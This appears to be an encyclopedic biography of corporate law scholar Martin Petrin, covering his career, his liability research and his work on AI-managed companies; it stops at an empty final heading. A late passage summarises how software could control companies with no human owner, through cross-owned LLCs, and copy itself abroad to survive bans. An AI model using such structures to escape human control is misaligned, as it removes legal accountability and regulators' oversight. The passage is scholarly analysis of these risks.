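# Martin Petrin: career in corporate law and work on artificial intelligence in company management

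## Education, legal practice and academic posts

Martin Petrin is a scholar of corporate law at York University in Toronto, where he holds the Jarislowsky Dimma Mooney Chair in Corporate Governance. The post belongs to both Osgoode Hall Law School and the Schulich School of Business. Corporate governance is the set of rules and practices that determine who makes decisions in a company and who can hold them to account. Petrin has written on the subject for most of his career, often comparing how different countries handle it. Since 2019 he has also written on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could run companies, and since 2026 on who is responsible when a company's AI causes harm.

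Before York, he taught at University College London (UCL) and then at Western University in London, Ontario. He left Western in 2025, though an old Western profile still lists him as a professor there.

### Degrees and legal practice

Petrin earned his first law degree and his Ph.D. in law, both magna cum laude, at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, according to his fullest faculty profile, Osgoode Hall Law School's *Martin Petrin*. The profile lists the first degree as a J.D., the American name for a professional law degree. His doctoral thesis was on vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. It compared civil-law countries, where law is based on codes, with common-law countries, where judges have built much of the law case by case, according to The Conversation's author profile from his London years.

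He also has an LL.M., a one-year master's degree, from Columbia Law School in New York. He received it in 2003, according to The Conversation. Columbia named him a Harlan Fiske Stone Scholar, an honour for high marks.

His last degree was a second doctorate, the S.J.D., the American research degree in law, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In 2010 he still described himself as a candidate for it in *The Curious Case of Directors' and Officers' Liability for Supervision and Management* (Petrin, 2010), where he also thanked the members of a 2009 UCLA seminar on corporate governance for their comments on his drafts.

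Before entering academia, he practised corporate and business law, advising clients on corporate governance, mergers and acquisitions, private equity investments and the personal liability of directors and officers. Osgoode says he worked at an international law firm but doesn't give its name or the years. He was probably there between Columbia in 2003 and the UCLA seminar in 2009, but that is a guess based on the gap in dates. He is admitted to the bar in New York and Switzerland.

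Petrin uses some of this experience in his teaching. In his mergers and acquisitions classes, he usually has students negotiate with each other using material from real deals (Ateljevic, 2025, *Professor Martin Petrin*).

### University College London

Petrin probably joined UCL's Faculty of Laws in the three years before June 2013, though neither Osgoode nor Western gives the year. His byline on the 2010 article lists UCLA and no employer. In *Reconceptualizing the Theory of the Firm* (Petrin, 2013), which appeared in an issue dated June 2013, he is listed as an assistant professor at UCL with a completed S.J.D.

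Petrin's profiles give him two titles over the next few years. The Conversation lists him as an associate professor at the top of its page and as a senior lecturer further down. The author note for a book he co-edited in 2017, which the bookseller Abbey's reproduces, has "Senior Lecturer". These were most likely two names for the same rank, since British universities have traditionally had senior lecturers where North American ones have associate professors. By then he was also deputy director of UCL's Centre for Commercial Law.

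The earliest dated record of his full professorship is the University of Leeds' *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019), a notice for a talk he gave on 18 November that year. It lists him as Professor of Corporate Law and Governance and Vice Dean (Innovation) at UCL, though Osgoode gives the second title as "Innovation & Enterprise". He was therefore promoted between 2017 and late 2019. In 2018 he won the EXALT Excellence Award for law teaching.

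### Western University and the Dancap chair

Two months after the Leeds talk, Petrin was in Canada, where he took up a new chair in corporate governance at Western University. A gift from Aubrey Dan, an entrepreneur and Broadway producer who runs several companies under the name Dancap, had made the post possible. In December 2017 Western University (2017) announced that Dan would put $4.5 million into three endowed research chairs, which are professorships supported by the income from an invested fund. Western matched the money, bringing the initial endowment for the three to $9 million. The other two chairs were in consumer behaviour and in change and innovation. Western planned the corporate governance chair from the start as a joint post between its management department and its Faculty of Law, and hoped it would lead to new teaching that combined the two subjects.

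Petrin became the first holder of the Dancap Private Equity Chair in Corporate Governance in January 2020. Western Law's *For Professor Martin Petrin, the future is now* (2020) described him that November as "on leave from University College London", so he kept his London post for at least most of his first year in Ontario. Neither Western nor Osgoode says when he gave it up.

When Western later advertised for Petrin's successor in the joint chair, the British Academy of Management's *Applications for the Dancap Private Equity Chair in Corporate Governance* described a renewable five-year term in the chair, in addition to a tenured appointment divided equally between management and law. Petrin's own contract may have differed in the details, but he did take on administrative work in the management department as its associate chair for research.

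In December 2023 Western gave him one of its first Research Excellence Awards, in the Outstanding Scholar category. According to Western Law's *Western honours Professor Martin Petrin as Outstanding Scholar in Research Excellence Awards* (2023), the category is for faculty "at the associate professor level", but Petrin had been a full professor in London four years earlier. Western University's *Martin Petrin*, a profile that seems from its publication list to date from about 2024, lists him as "Professor". He may have joined Western as an associate professor and been promoted around the time of the award, or the university may have applied its own category loosely.

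### York University and the Jarislowsky Dimma Mooney chair

The move to York became public in the summer of 2025. On 10 August, Miller posted *Two positions at Western Law* (2025) to a mailing list of law-and-economics scholars, announcing that Western was hiring for the Dancap chair. In September, YFile's *Osgoode expands faculty with experts in property, governance and justice* (2025) introduced Petrin to York's staff as one of three new permanent, full-time members of the law school. The day he started is not on record.

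Petrin's chair at York is older than the one he left. The Schulich and Osgoode schools set it up together in 2006, according to Schulich School of Business' *William A. Dimma Memorial Initiative*. The donors included the Jarislowsky Foundation and William Dimma, a former president of the company that published the *Toronto Star*. The first holder was Edward Waitzer, a partner at the Toronto law firm Stikeman Elliott who had earlier chaired the Ontario Securities Commission, the province's market regulator. York University announced his appointment in July 2007 in *Legal Luminary Edward J. Waitzer Appointed Chair in Corporate Governance* (2007), and he held the chair until 2020, according to The Intercept's *Edward Waitzer*.

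So the two chairs have much the same design, and Petrin has worked both in a law school and among management scholars since 2020. At York he also co-directs, with Poonam Puri, a master's programme in business law at OsgoodePD, the part of the law school that teaches working professionals. In late 2025 he was planning a course in advanced corporate law for the following summer. He told Ateljevic that working in several countries had taught him "humility about legal solutions", since a rule that works well in one place may need changes to work in another.

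### Visiting posts, grants, textbook and consulting

Petrin was the Kwa Geok Choo Distinguished Visitor at the National University of Singapore in 2023. He returned from 11 to 29 August 2025 to teach a course called Anglo-American Corporate Governance, according to NUS Law's *Martin Petrin*. He has also taught as a visiting professor on the London programmes of Notre Dame and New York University, and held a visiting professorship in business law at Western, presumably before he joined the staff there. Earlier, by the middle of his UCL years, he had been a visiting scholar at the University of Cambridge and at the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg that specialises in comparative private law.

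The grant most relevant to Petrin's later work is an Insight Grant on AI and corporate governance from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a Canadian federal research funder. He is the principal investigator. Osgoode does not give the amount or year. He has also held a research fellowship from the Swiss National Science Foundation and been a collaborator on a project funded by the Law Foundation of Ontario.

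Petrin wrote the textbook *Corporate Governance: Law, Regulation and Theory* with Marc Moore. Palgrave Macmillan published the first edition in 2017, and the second came out in 2025. Moore was teaching at Cambridge when the first edition appeared, took a chair at UCL in 2019, and has been at Nottingham since January 2025, according to the University of Nottingham's *Marc Moore*.

Governments have also asked Petrin for advice. His largest recorded work of this kind is a 60,000-word report he co-wrote in 2015 for the States of Alderney, the government of a small Channel Island with its own company law. The work involved comparing that law with the United Kingdom's and looking for gaps. He has also responded to public consultations, including two by the Law Commission of England and Wales, in 2013 and 2021, on when companies should be liable for wrongdoing. In 2016 he wrote a briefing for a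 House of Commons committee on whether foreign takeovers should have to pass a public interest test.

### Boards, executives and the liability of companies

Petrin assumes his readers know some company law. Shareholders invest in a company and elect its directors. The directors form the board, which meets from time to time to settle strategy, approve the biggest transactions, and hire or dismiss the chief executive. The executives, called "officers" in American law, run the business from day to day. Petrin includes the president, the chief financial officer and anyone else with significant policy-making functions in this group. One person can be both a director and an executive, and chief executives often are. "Managers" covers both groups.

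Managers owe fiduciary duties to the company because they handle other people's money. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide with reasonable diligence, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own. If a director buys land from the company for far below its value, the claim belongs to the company, and a customer or neighbour who loses out needs another ground to sue.

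Economists use the term "agency costs" for the losses that arise because managers may serve their own interests instead of the shareholders'. A standard example is a chief executive who overpays for a rival because bigger companies pay their bosses more. Much of corporate governance exists to limit these losses.

A company can do wrong only through people. Attribution is the legal step of treating a person's act or state of mind as the company's own, or making the company answer for it. One approach considers only senior officials. As Petrin recounts, nineteenth-century German scholars called these officials the company's "organs" and held that what an organ did in office, the company did. Vicarious liability also covers junior employees. If a delivery driver carelessly runs over a pedestrian while on the job, the employer has to pay even if head office did nothing wrong. The driver is also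 liable, as is a director who personally injures someone while on company business. The victim can sue the individual, the company or both.

Each of these rules applies only if a human acted or failed to act. Petrin told Ateljevic that corporate law "assumes human decision-makers", and he thinks it works less well once AI systems begin to act more independently.

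## Research on corporate liability and the nature of the firm

Before he turned to AI, Petrin worked for years on who should pay when a company injures someone other than its shareholders. In his 2010 article *The Curious Case of Directors' and Officers' Liability for Supervision and Management*, he examined American lawsuits in which such outsiders tried to hold individual managers liable for running a business badly or failing to supervise its staff.

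### When managers are personally liable to outsiders

The best known of these cases is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1986. The board of a condominium association had not provided adequate lighting, and an intruder robbed and attacked a resident in her unit. The court held that she could sue the board members individually. After a shooting injured a customer at a shopping mall, a New York court took a similar view in 2008 of officers who had cut security there to increase profits. In the largest judgment against a manager that Petrin reports, a federal court held the president of a reinsurance management firm liable for $132.3 million because he had been careless about the risks he took on for a client.

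Other courts have refused to hold managers liable for failing to supervise employees. A Pennsylvania court, for example, rejected such a claim against the president of a helicopter company over a mechanic whose work led to an accident. Petrin found the decisions hard to reconcile. The supervision cases he discusses all involved closely held companies, which have few shareholders, but courts apply the same rules to managers of large public companies.

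His main complaint is that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, undercuts the protection that corporate law gives managers. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts rarely second-guess an honest business decision. Even when they do, shareholders must usually prove gross negligence, and a company's charter can bar claims for damages against directors who were merely careless. An outsider who sues in tort only has to prove ordinary carelessness, so a manager can be liable to outsiders for a decision that corporate law would protect from shareholders' claims. Justice Mosk, who dissented in *Frances T.*, pointed out that since every decision affects both groups, managers would always have to meet the stricter standard for outsiders.

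The majority in that case had a fair reason for having two standards. Shareholders choose to take a risk and hope to profit from it, while the victim of an attack has done neither. The argument from consistency doesn't refute that reason.

Petrin relies more heavily on a distinction between internal duties, which managers owe only to the company, and external duties, which they owe to other people. He suggests asking whether an ordinary person would owe the duty too. Everyone has to drive carefully, for example, but only people who work for a company can have a duty to supervise its staff. Another useful question is whether the manager caused the harm directly or someone else's act came in between. In *Donnelly v. Handy*, a Louisiana case from 1982, a couple sued an officer of the company that had built their house, alleging that he had supervised the work badly. The court held that he owed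 the duty to supervise only to the company. The couple would have had a claim against him if he had carelessly damaged their property himself.

Under the rule he proposes, managers who breach an internal duty would be personally liable to outsiders only for fraud or intentional harm. The threshold for external duties would be gross negligence. The company would remain liable in both cases.

Suppose the only director of a company that owns a shop saves money by leaving the car park unlit, and a robber injures a customer there. Her losses are $500,000, and she sues both the company and the director. If a court finds both careless under ordinary tort law, she can collect the full amount from either, but only once. Under Petrin's rule, the lighting is a management matter, so her claim against the director fails unless he intended customers to be harmed. The company still owes her $500,000. If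 it has only $100,000 left and no insurance, she cannot recover the other $400,000, which she could otherwise have sought from the director's own savings.

The result may change if the director injures her himself, for example by reversing a company van into her. His duty not to injure her is external. If he was merely inattentive, only the company is liable, but if he was drunk, a court would probably find him grossly negligent, and she could sue him as well.

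Petrin's proposal is weakest when the company is insolvent. He recognises that outsiders mostly pursue managers when the company cannot pay, so his rule would stop victims from suing managers in the cases where they most need a second defendant. He accepts this mainly on economic grounds. A company can insure itself more cheaply than its managers can and spread losses among shareholders and customers. If it pays for the harm it causes, its prices will reflect that harm. Managers who could lose everything they own may become too cautious, and they have other reasons to behave well, including their jobs and reputations. But much of this reasoning assumes that the company does pay. Timothy Glynn, another legal scholar, had proposed nearly the opposite rule, under which the highest-ranking officer would be liable for all of a company's torts and would then arrange insurance or indemnities. Petrin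 objected that the officer would suffer if the insurer or the company failed to pay, but under his own rule the victim bears the risk of not being paid.

Some countries already limit the personal liability of people who act for companies. At the time of the article, victims in Denmark, Finland and Sweden could sue only the employer for an employee's tort, while French and Dutch law generally held employees personally liable only for gross negligence or worse.

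This works only if a company can be liable even when no individual is. Petrin finds support in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which New York's highest court held a carmaker responsible for inspecting its finished cars without asking which employee had been negligent. Swiss and German law, by contrast, still required a wrong by some person acting for the company, at least in theory. Entity-level liability holds a company liable for its own failure to meet a standard, without proof that any one person was at fault. Petrin later applied this idea to AI.

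### Three theories of the firm

If a company can owe duties of its own, the question arises of what a company is. In *Reconceptualizing the Theory of the Firm* (2013), Petrin concluded that lawyers should mostly stop asking this question.

He traces three answers. The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny held that a company is a fiction, which the state creates so that the company can own property. It has no mind, so it cannot be guilty of anything. Savigny did accept liability without fault, however, and helped draft a Prussian law that imposed it on railway companies. His later opponent Otto von Gierke thought a company was a real entity with a will of its own. It could commit torts and crimes, but only through its senior officials, or organs. On the aggregate theory, a company is just the people in it and the agreements between them, and its rights belong to them. A federal court in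 California reasoned this way in 1882 when it held that people do not lose the constitutional protection of their property by joining a corporation.

Petrin thinks judges can use these theories to justify almost any result. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the US Supreme Court treated companies as persons when it protected them from unreasonable searches, but denied them the privilege against self-incrimination on the ground that they were not persons. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court struck down limits on what companies could spend to influence elections. Scholars have found both the aggregate and the real-entity theory in the majority's opinion, while Justice Stevens, dissenting, called companies legal fictions with no beliefs or desires. Both sides of the debate over corporate social responsibility have also relied on theories of the firm. Merrick Dodd argued in 1932 that companies can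 have duties to society because they are real. Fifty years later, Daniel Fischel argued that companies are fictions and so cannot have such duties.

The theories also produce odd results for victims. In California a company pays punitive damages, which are meant to punish the wrongdoer, only if a director, officer or other senior manager was involved in the wrong or knowingly kept on an unfit employee. If a junior employee maliciously injures someone, the victim may get no punitive damages from the company, although the injury is the same as if a senior manager had caused it. Petrin traces this rule to Gierke's idea of corporate organs.

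Petrin also finds newer economic theories unsatisfactory. The most influential describes a firm as a nexus of contracts among investors, staff, suppliers and others. He objects that if a firm is only a set of contracts, it is unclear what a victim could sue.

He proposes instead to derive a firm's rights and duties from its economic and social function. A company keeps business assets separate from its owners' assets, and usually limits what the owners can lose, so that the owners can pursue a profit. It should generally have the rights it needs for that purpose, such as the right to advertise. A kosher food producer might even claim religious freedom against a regulation that threatened its business, though most commercial companies would struggle to make such a case. Prices should include the cost of the harm a business does, so the company should be liable for wrongs by employees of any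 rank. Courts could also combine what several employees knew, even if none of them knew enough individually to be at fault.

Petrin then considers the effects on everyone else, which may justify imposing further duties or limiting a right that would be profitable. In *Citizens United*, he argues, the Court should have weighed the company's interest in political speech against the danger of distorting elections, and considered that the company was a non-profit.

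He admits that the approach does not settle cases on its own. Two judges who disagree about how much corporate money distorts elections would still disagree about *Citizens United*, although they would at least be arguing about elections. A judge could also manipulate a balancing test as easily as a theory of legal fictions.

In 2013, Petrin took no general position on whether companies owe duties to the public, but he thought such duties could be justified where a company's activities would foreseeably cause serious harm that outweighed their benefits. He also doubted that outsiders can protect themselves by bargaining, citing Barnali Choudhury's point that people living near the Union Carbide factory in Bhopal were unlikely to have bargained over the risk of an explosion. Petrin and Choudhury later wrote *Corporate Duties to the Public* (2019), a book on what companies owe to people other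 than their shareholders.

### Coase's theory and companies that rent AI

In 2024 Petrin returned to the nature of the firm, asking where one firm ends and another begins. He argued in *AI, New Technologies, and Corporate Governance*, published in the *Seattle University Law Review*, that new technologies are tying firms to each other and to the market in ways that existing models do not handle well (Petrin, 2024). He discussed much of the same material in a lecture in Singapore, which he published as *The Impact of AI and New Technologies on Corporate Governance and Regulation* (Petrin, 2024).

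The model he tests comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could trade with each other. He answered that trading itself has costs, which economists call transaction costs. A restaurant could hire a new cook every evening, but it would have to find one and agree on a price each time. It is cheaper to employ a cook and tell her what to make. Organising work inside the firm also has costs, so the same restaurant may still buy its bread from a bakery. Firms grow when it becomes cheaper to do more things themselves, and shrink when buying becomes cheaper. Technology lowers both costs, since software makes it easier to supervise workers and to find suppliers. Its effect on the size of firms depends on which cost falls faster, and that will vary by industry.

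Coase distinguished sharply between the firm, where managers direct the work, and the market, where prices do. Petrin thinks three developments make this distinction less clear. One is AI-as-a-service, AI that a company rents from an outside provider, which he says leaves the customer's boundaries "perforated". The provider controls the algorithms even when the system influences important parts of the customer's business, so the two firms in effect share authority. What the system learns from the customer's data may also flow back to the provider at almost no cost.

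Petrin uses the term "reverse access" for arrangements in which ordinary people supply a business with the assets it depends on. Uber does not own its drivers' cars, and Airbnb does not own the homes its guests stay in. A theory that measures firms by their property would make Uber look small. Petrin finds it more realistic to count the drivers and cars as part of the firm.

Online platforms also combine features of firms and markets. Uber says it only connects riders with independent drivers, but it sets the fares. Airbnb lets hosts set their own prices or let Airbnb set them, and Amazon lets merchants set prices but keeps some power to intervene. Where a platform controls the price, its transactions look more like those inside a firm.

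The most immediately useful part of this work for a company concerns dependence on AI providers. Petrin describes a provider that demands new terms after its system has learned from a customer's data. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company pays $200,000 a year and is renewing its contract for three years. A rival offers an equally good system at the same price, but moving the data and training the new system would cost $300,000. Staying at the old price would cost $600,000 over the three years and leaving would cost $900,000, so the provider can raise its price to almost $300,000 a year before it makes financial sense to leave. If the provider has also used what it learned to improve the product it sells to competitors, the company can't undo that loss by switching. The size of the problem depends on how much the system has been customised. A company that uses a standard chatbot could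 probably leave within weeks.

Petrin advises boards to protect their access to outside resources and to become less dependent on them. He takes this advice from resource dependence theory, which management scholars developed in the 1970s and corporate lawyers mostly ignored. Airbnb has explored building homes and Uber has invested in self-driving cars, which would make both companies less reliant on other people's property. A company that rents AI can try to negotiate a clause that keeps its data separate from the provider's other work, although many companies lack the bargaining power. Petrin thought in 2024 that many boards had not yet considered the issue.

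He wants regulators to secure fair access to AI on reasonable terms, make the systems more transparent, and address who benefits from what the systems learn. The AI rules emerging at the time addressed transparency but not the other two aims. He also wants rules for fair competition on large platforms, including between a platform and the businesses that sell through it, and credits the European Union with leading on this.

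It is less clear that Coase's theory faces a serious problem. Petrin acknowledges in a footnote that some versions of it already allow for hybrids between firms and markets. In a blog summary of the Seattle article, also titled *AI, New Technologies, and Corporate Governance*, he wrote that transaction-cost models "remain useful" for predicting when firms emerge and how large they become. He prefers to see the firm as a network of people who have made investments around a critical resource, a view that fits Uber and its drivers rather well.

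A supplier that raises its price once a customer is locked in is a standard problem in transaction-cost economics, especially in the work of Oliver Williamson, who built on Coase. Economists usually predict that the customer will insist on a long contract with safeguards or bring the work in-house, which is close to Petrin's advice to boards. The theory can also explain reverse access: an app makes it easy to find a driver for a single trip, so Uber has less reason to buy cars. The flow of knowledge back to the provider is more unusual, but an economist could treat it as part of what the customer unknowingly gives in exchange for the service.

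Calling platforms hybrids has a drawback, because it removes the fairly clear test that Coase's original line gave. Under that test, Uber's control over fares would put its drivers inside the firm, but with a third category it is no longer clear where they belong. The label would be little help to a court deciding whether Uber owes a driver the minimum wage or owes an injured passenger compensation. Petrin's advice from 2013 would be to look at what the company does and whom it affects.

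## The thought experiment of companies managed by AI

In November 2025 Petrin told Ateljevic that he had begun studying AI nearly a decade earlier, when the subject "seemed quite futuristic" and people doubted that AI could ever play a meaningful part in company decisions. On 9 April 2019 he summarised a working paper on the subject on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog. The finished article, *Corporate Management in the Age of AI*, appeared in that year's volume of the *Columbia Business Law Review*. He covered the same material in the first half of his Singapore lecture in August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

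Petrin first asks whether AI could run a company. He then supposes that it does and works out what would happen to corporate governance.

### Software with a seat on the board

Petrin starts with press stories about AI in company management. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, said it had put an algorithm called Vital on its board, with a vote on investments. In 2016 Tieto, a Finnish software company, announced that an AI system had joined the leadership team of a new business unit. By the time of the lecture, a Portuguese entrepreneur, João Ferrão dos Santos, had made ChatGPT chief executive of a start-up, given it $1,000 and an hour of human work a day, and asked for the most profitable company possible. ChatGPT generated a plan for an online shop selling clothes designed with AI.

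Petrin thinks such stories are often overstated, partly because most jurisdictions do not let a company appoint a non-human director. Vital, for example, never became a director under Hong Kong law, according to *Robots in the Boardroom* (Möslein, 2017). The human directors treated it as a board member "with observer status", and it did not have an equal vote on all financial decisions. It analysed data on possible investments and helped the firm approve two of them.

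A newer case, which is harder to dismiss, dates from October 2025, when Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, a research summary from the business school INSEAD. Having one vote on a board is still far from running a company. In a 2015 World Economic Forum survey, cited in Axios' *AI shakes up corporate boards* (2024), 45% of respondents expected the first AI directors by 2025.

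### How much of the work needs judgment

To find out what AI would have to do, Petrin divides managers' work into routine administrative work, such as scheduling and reporting, and judgment work, which needs creative, analytical, strategic or interpersonal skill. He then uses two surveys of how managers spend their time.

The consulting firm Accenture surveyed managers below board level in 14 countries and 17 industries. The managers spent 53% of their time on administrative coordination and control, 30% on solving problems and collaborating, 10% on strategy and innovation, and 7% on relational tasks. Petrin concludes that AI can already do more than half of their work or will soon be able to.

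Directors do much less administration. McKinsey, another consulting firm, asked how they divided their time, and Petrin estimates in a footnote how much of it is judgment work. He counts all of the time spent on strategy, organisation and relations with shareholders and others, and assumes that "at least half" of the rest also qualifies. Taking exactly half gives the following:

| Directors' tasks | Share of time | Judgment work |
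|---|---:|---:|
| Strategy | 27% | 27% |
| Performance management | 20% | 10% |
| Organisation, culture and talent | 13% | 13% |
| Investments, mergers and acquisitions | 12% | 6% |
| Core governance and compliance | 10% | 5% |
| Relational tasks | 9% | 9% |
| Risk management | 9% | 4.5% |
| Total | 100% | 74.5% |

Petrin's figure is approximately 72%. He doesn't explain the difference, which may be a slip or due to rounding. The total depends much more on the assumption about the four mixed categories. If only a quarter of that work needed judgment, the total would be about 62%, and if three quarters did, it would be about 87%. He also estimates that AI could handle roughly 20% of board tasks, although his 72% figure would leave 28% for administrative work. Most board work needs judgment under each of these assumptions, but the exact percentage is too uncertain to be useful.

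The surveys help show which tasks an AI manager would have to take over, but not whether it would do them well. The hours spent on a task also do not measure its importance. A board might spend one afternoon a year deciding whether to replace the chief executive, and that could be its most important decision. The categories are rough, too. Compliance may look routine, but it can include deciding whether to report a problem to a regulator.

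Tests of AI on actual tasks are better evidence, and Petrin had two by the time he published the lecture. In one, the strategy specialists Christian Stadler and Martin Reeves asked ChatGPT for disruptive business ideas for a large European transport company. It suggested a personalised planning app, ride-sharing, a hyperloop and a luggage delivery service. These were much like the ideas a group of executives had produced in a workshop. In the other, a testing service scored GPT-4's answers to a standard test of creative thinking. The model placed in the top 1% for both originality and number of ideas, compared with 2,700 college students who had taken the test earlier.

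Both tests measured the production of ideas. A board more often has to choose between other people's ideas, and to notice when the person proposing one has something to gain.

### Sceptics and believers

Petrin sorts commentators into "sceptics", who think AI will assist human judgment but not replace it, and "believers", who think it will eventually do judgment work alone. The sceptics include Vegard Kolbjørnsrud, Richard Amico and Robert Thomas, who reported the Accenture survey and expected AI to take over only administrative management. The believers include Möslein and, for the professions more generally, Richard and Daniel Susskind.

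Petrin leans towards the believers. In his 2019 summary, *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he said he found it harder to believe that humans would always be superior at something than to imagine machines that beat them at everything. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who says this will never happen, but a sceptic can accept it and still think that the change is very far off, or that companies will want a human in charge for reasons other than skill, such as having someone to hold responsible.

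He also argues that AI already suggests expert decisions, and that it is "not an insurmountable step" from there to making them. The difference can be small in practice, because a chief executive who approves every recommendation without thinking about it has already handed over the decision, even if the company's documents say otherwise.

Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, were more cautious. They held that the AI of the time was "not going to replace humans in the C-suite", because it needed plenty of relevant data and a question that predictions from the data could usefully answer. They also complained that much legal writing on AI assumed a lot about what the technology could do without explaining its limits. Petrin's thought experiment is open to that complaint, since its entire second half depends on an assumption about future AI. The two articles are compatible,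 however, because Armour and Eidenmüller were describing the systems of 2019, and they also considered what would happen if later ones replaced human directors.

### One system instead of a board and executives

If AI masters work that requires judgment, Petrin expects boards to shrink as AI takes over more of their tasks, until one system has replaced all the directors. He calls this a fused board. Companies have several directors partly because people with different backgrounds notice different things, and partly because one person could not do all the work. Petrin thinks programmers could reproduce the benefits of a varied group in software, which would also decide faster. Shareholders might still choose the system, and could switch to one that takes more or less risk.

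The next step is fused management, in which the division between the board and the executives disappears. Boards exist largely to limit agency costs, but software has no salary or career of its own. Petrin argues that if it has no conflict of interest, those costs fall sharply and there is little reason to keep a separate body to monitor it. It also has the time to do the work of both the board and the executives.

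Petrin's argument is most vulnerable here. In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), Enriques and Zetzsche criticised comparing supposedly perfect machines with fallible humans. For them the key question is whether "the human being that selects or controls the firm's tech" has a conflict of interest. For example, a chief executive whose bonus depends on sales might choose management software that maximises sales at the expense of profit. Although the software has no interests of its own, it will efficiently serve hers, and the shareholders will lose money much as they did before she adopted it.

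Petrin cites Enriques and Zetzsche's article only in a footnote, as a contrary view that technology may make agency problems worse. His suggestion that shareholders could choose the system partly answers this concern, since it would take the choice away from executives. But a large company may have thousands of shareholders, few of whom would study the competing programs. Someone would have to draw up a shortlist, check the settings and decide when to switch. That person could also have a conflict of interest, and would be doing much of what a board does now. Enriques and Zetzsche think it unrealistic for shareholders to bypass the board and monitor management themselves. They expect boards to remain for the foreseeable future and to oversee the technology, perhaps through special committees.

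Armour and Eidenmüller take a middle position. They agree that automated decisions should reduce agency costs, but expect new ones to arise among the people who set up and test the systems. These people may be fewer than today's managers, but each mistake or self-interested act could affect the whole company. If a company rents its AI, some of these people would work for the provider.

### Liability without human managers

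The threat of personal liability is supposed to deter managers from breaching their fiduciary duties, and the damages compensate the company. Petrin describes three things that could happen to this system once there are no human managers.

Lawmakers might abolish managerial liability, which Petrin finds plausible because shareholders' lawsuits against managers are already rare and difficult in many countries. But the company would then have to bear its own losses, even when the software was badly made.

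The law might instead allow claims against the AI itself. AI systems have no legal personality, so they cannot currently be defendants, though a system could operate through a company that sells management services. Lawmakers would also have to require a certain amount of capital, because claimants cannot collect a judgment from a defendant with no assets.

In 2019 Petrin thought a third option, resembling product liability, was arguably more likely. Under it, the company or its shareholders would sue whoever designed, programmed or sold the software, and a court would ask whether the system was defective or fell short of standards set in advance.

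Suppose a management system spends $50 million to buy a rival company that turns out to be worthless. The loss alone would not prove that the software was defective, since good managers also make bad purchases. The company would have a much better claim against the developer if the system was supposed to check the rival's debts and failed to do so. The case would be harder if the software worked as designed but the company had given it a foolish target. The developer would blame the target, and there might be no human manager to sue for choosing it.

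All three options mainly concern losses to the company, but Armour and Eidenmüller were more worried about harm to people outside it. They expected the first companies without human directors to be "self-driving subsidiaries", each performing a narrow function for a parent company. These might need little more than the technology of 2019. A parent could use such a subsidiary to avoid liability, because no human in it would answer for the harm it did.

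They considered official checks on the algorithms before use, and strict liability with compulsory insurance. Strict liability would mean that victims didn't have to prove fault, and the insurance would provide money to compensate them. Another possibility was to make shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings. If an insolvent subsidiary owed a victim $1 million, a shareholder with 10% would pay $100,000. Petrin mentions shareholder liability in a footnote as a further option, but notes the general resistance to it.

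### What an AI manager would aim for

Petrin also expects AI to change the purpose of companies. Human directors can work with a vague aim such as the long-term success of the business, but software would need specific targets, so a company would have to define its goals more clearly. He thinks that because AI can handle great complexity, it could balance the interests of shareholders, employees and others at once, and maximizing shareholder wealth might no longer be the only goal. At the very least, programmers could make the AI follow the law strictly.

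A system that can calculate trade-offs still needs someone to decide how much each interest counts. If closing a factory would save $5 million a year and eliminate 200 jobs, better software can estimate both effects more accurately, but it cannot determine whether the saving justifies the job losses. If shareholders choose the software, they may well pick a program that puts their interests first. Enriques and Zetzsche cite Christopher Bruner, another corporate law scholar, for the view that technology does not change the core questions of corporate purpose.

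Obeying the law strictly is also difficult because many legal duties, including the duty of care, depend on what is reasonable in the circumstances. Enriques and Zetzsche list handling incomplete law among the things machines do worse than people.

### Companies with no people in control

The companies described so far still have human shareholders, but an algorithmic entity has no continuing human owner or manager. LoPucki (2018) explained in *Algorithmic Entities* that someone might want one because the law treats software as property. A program therefore cannot own anything or make a contract, but a company can do both. A program in control of a company could, for example, run a chain of vending machines, hire people to restock them and pay the workers from the takings.

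Petrin describes a simple method, which he credits to LoPucki, for creating a company managed by AI. Someone forms a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware, names an algorithm as its manager in the operating agreement, and withdraws as its only member, or owner. The method probably doesn't work in that form, because under the Delaware Code an LLC with no members has to dissolve unless someone continues it. By default, the last member's personal representative has 90 days to do so, which would involve a human again.

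LoPucki doubted that the New York and uniform statutes allowed LLCs without members, so he relied on pairs of companies instead. One version came from Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. A person forms two LLCs, puts the same software in control of both, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, so the rule about companies without members does not apply.

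LoPucki thought that two Delaware corporations could do much the same by managing each other, because Delaware allows a corporation's charter to replace the board with another manager. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, with a charter that made an LLC its manager in place of a board. The state accepted the filing, which is some evidence that a corporation can do without human directors. But accepting a filing is not a court ruling, and no algorithm controlled this corporation.

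Bayern (2019) argued that autonomous entities were already possible and that preventing them would require fundamental changes to business law. He asked whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so never act. He had also argued that such entities add little risk, since any willing person could already let software run a company.

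LoPucki disagreed, because police can arrest that human, and friends or colleagues can pressure him. A program can't be arrested or pressured in this way, and it can copy itself into new companies abroad. LoPucki imagined ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. If a program had a company in each, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, there would be about a 35% chance of all ten imposing a ban, but in practice governments might copy one another or agree on a ban.

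Petrin thinks algorithmic entities could support charities but would more likely do harm, for instance through financial crime or undue political influence. He repeats LoPucki's warning that their rise is inevitable and requires drastic regulation. Enriques and Zetzsche, by contrast, call them "an arguably fringe phenomenon", and Armour and Eidenmüller regard talk of a threat to humanity as hyperbole.

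### When it might happen

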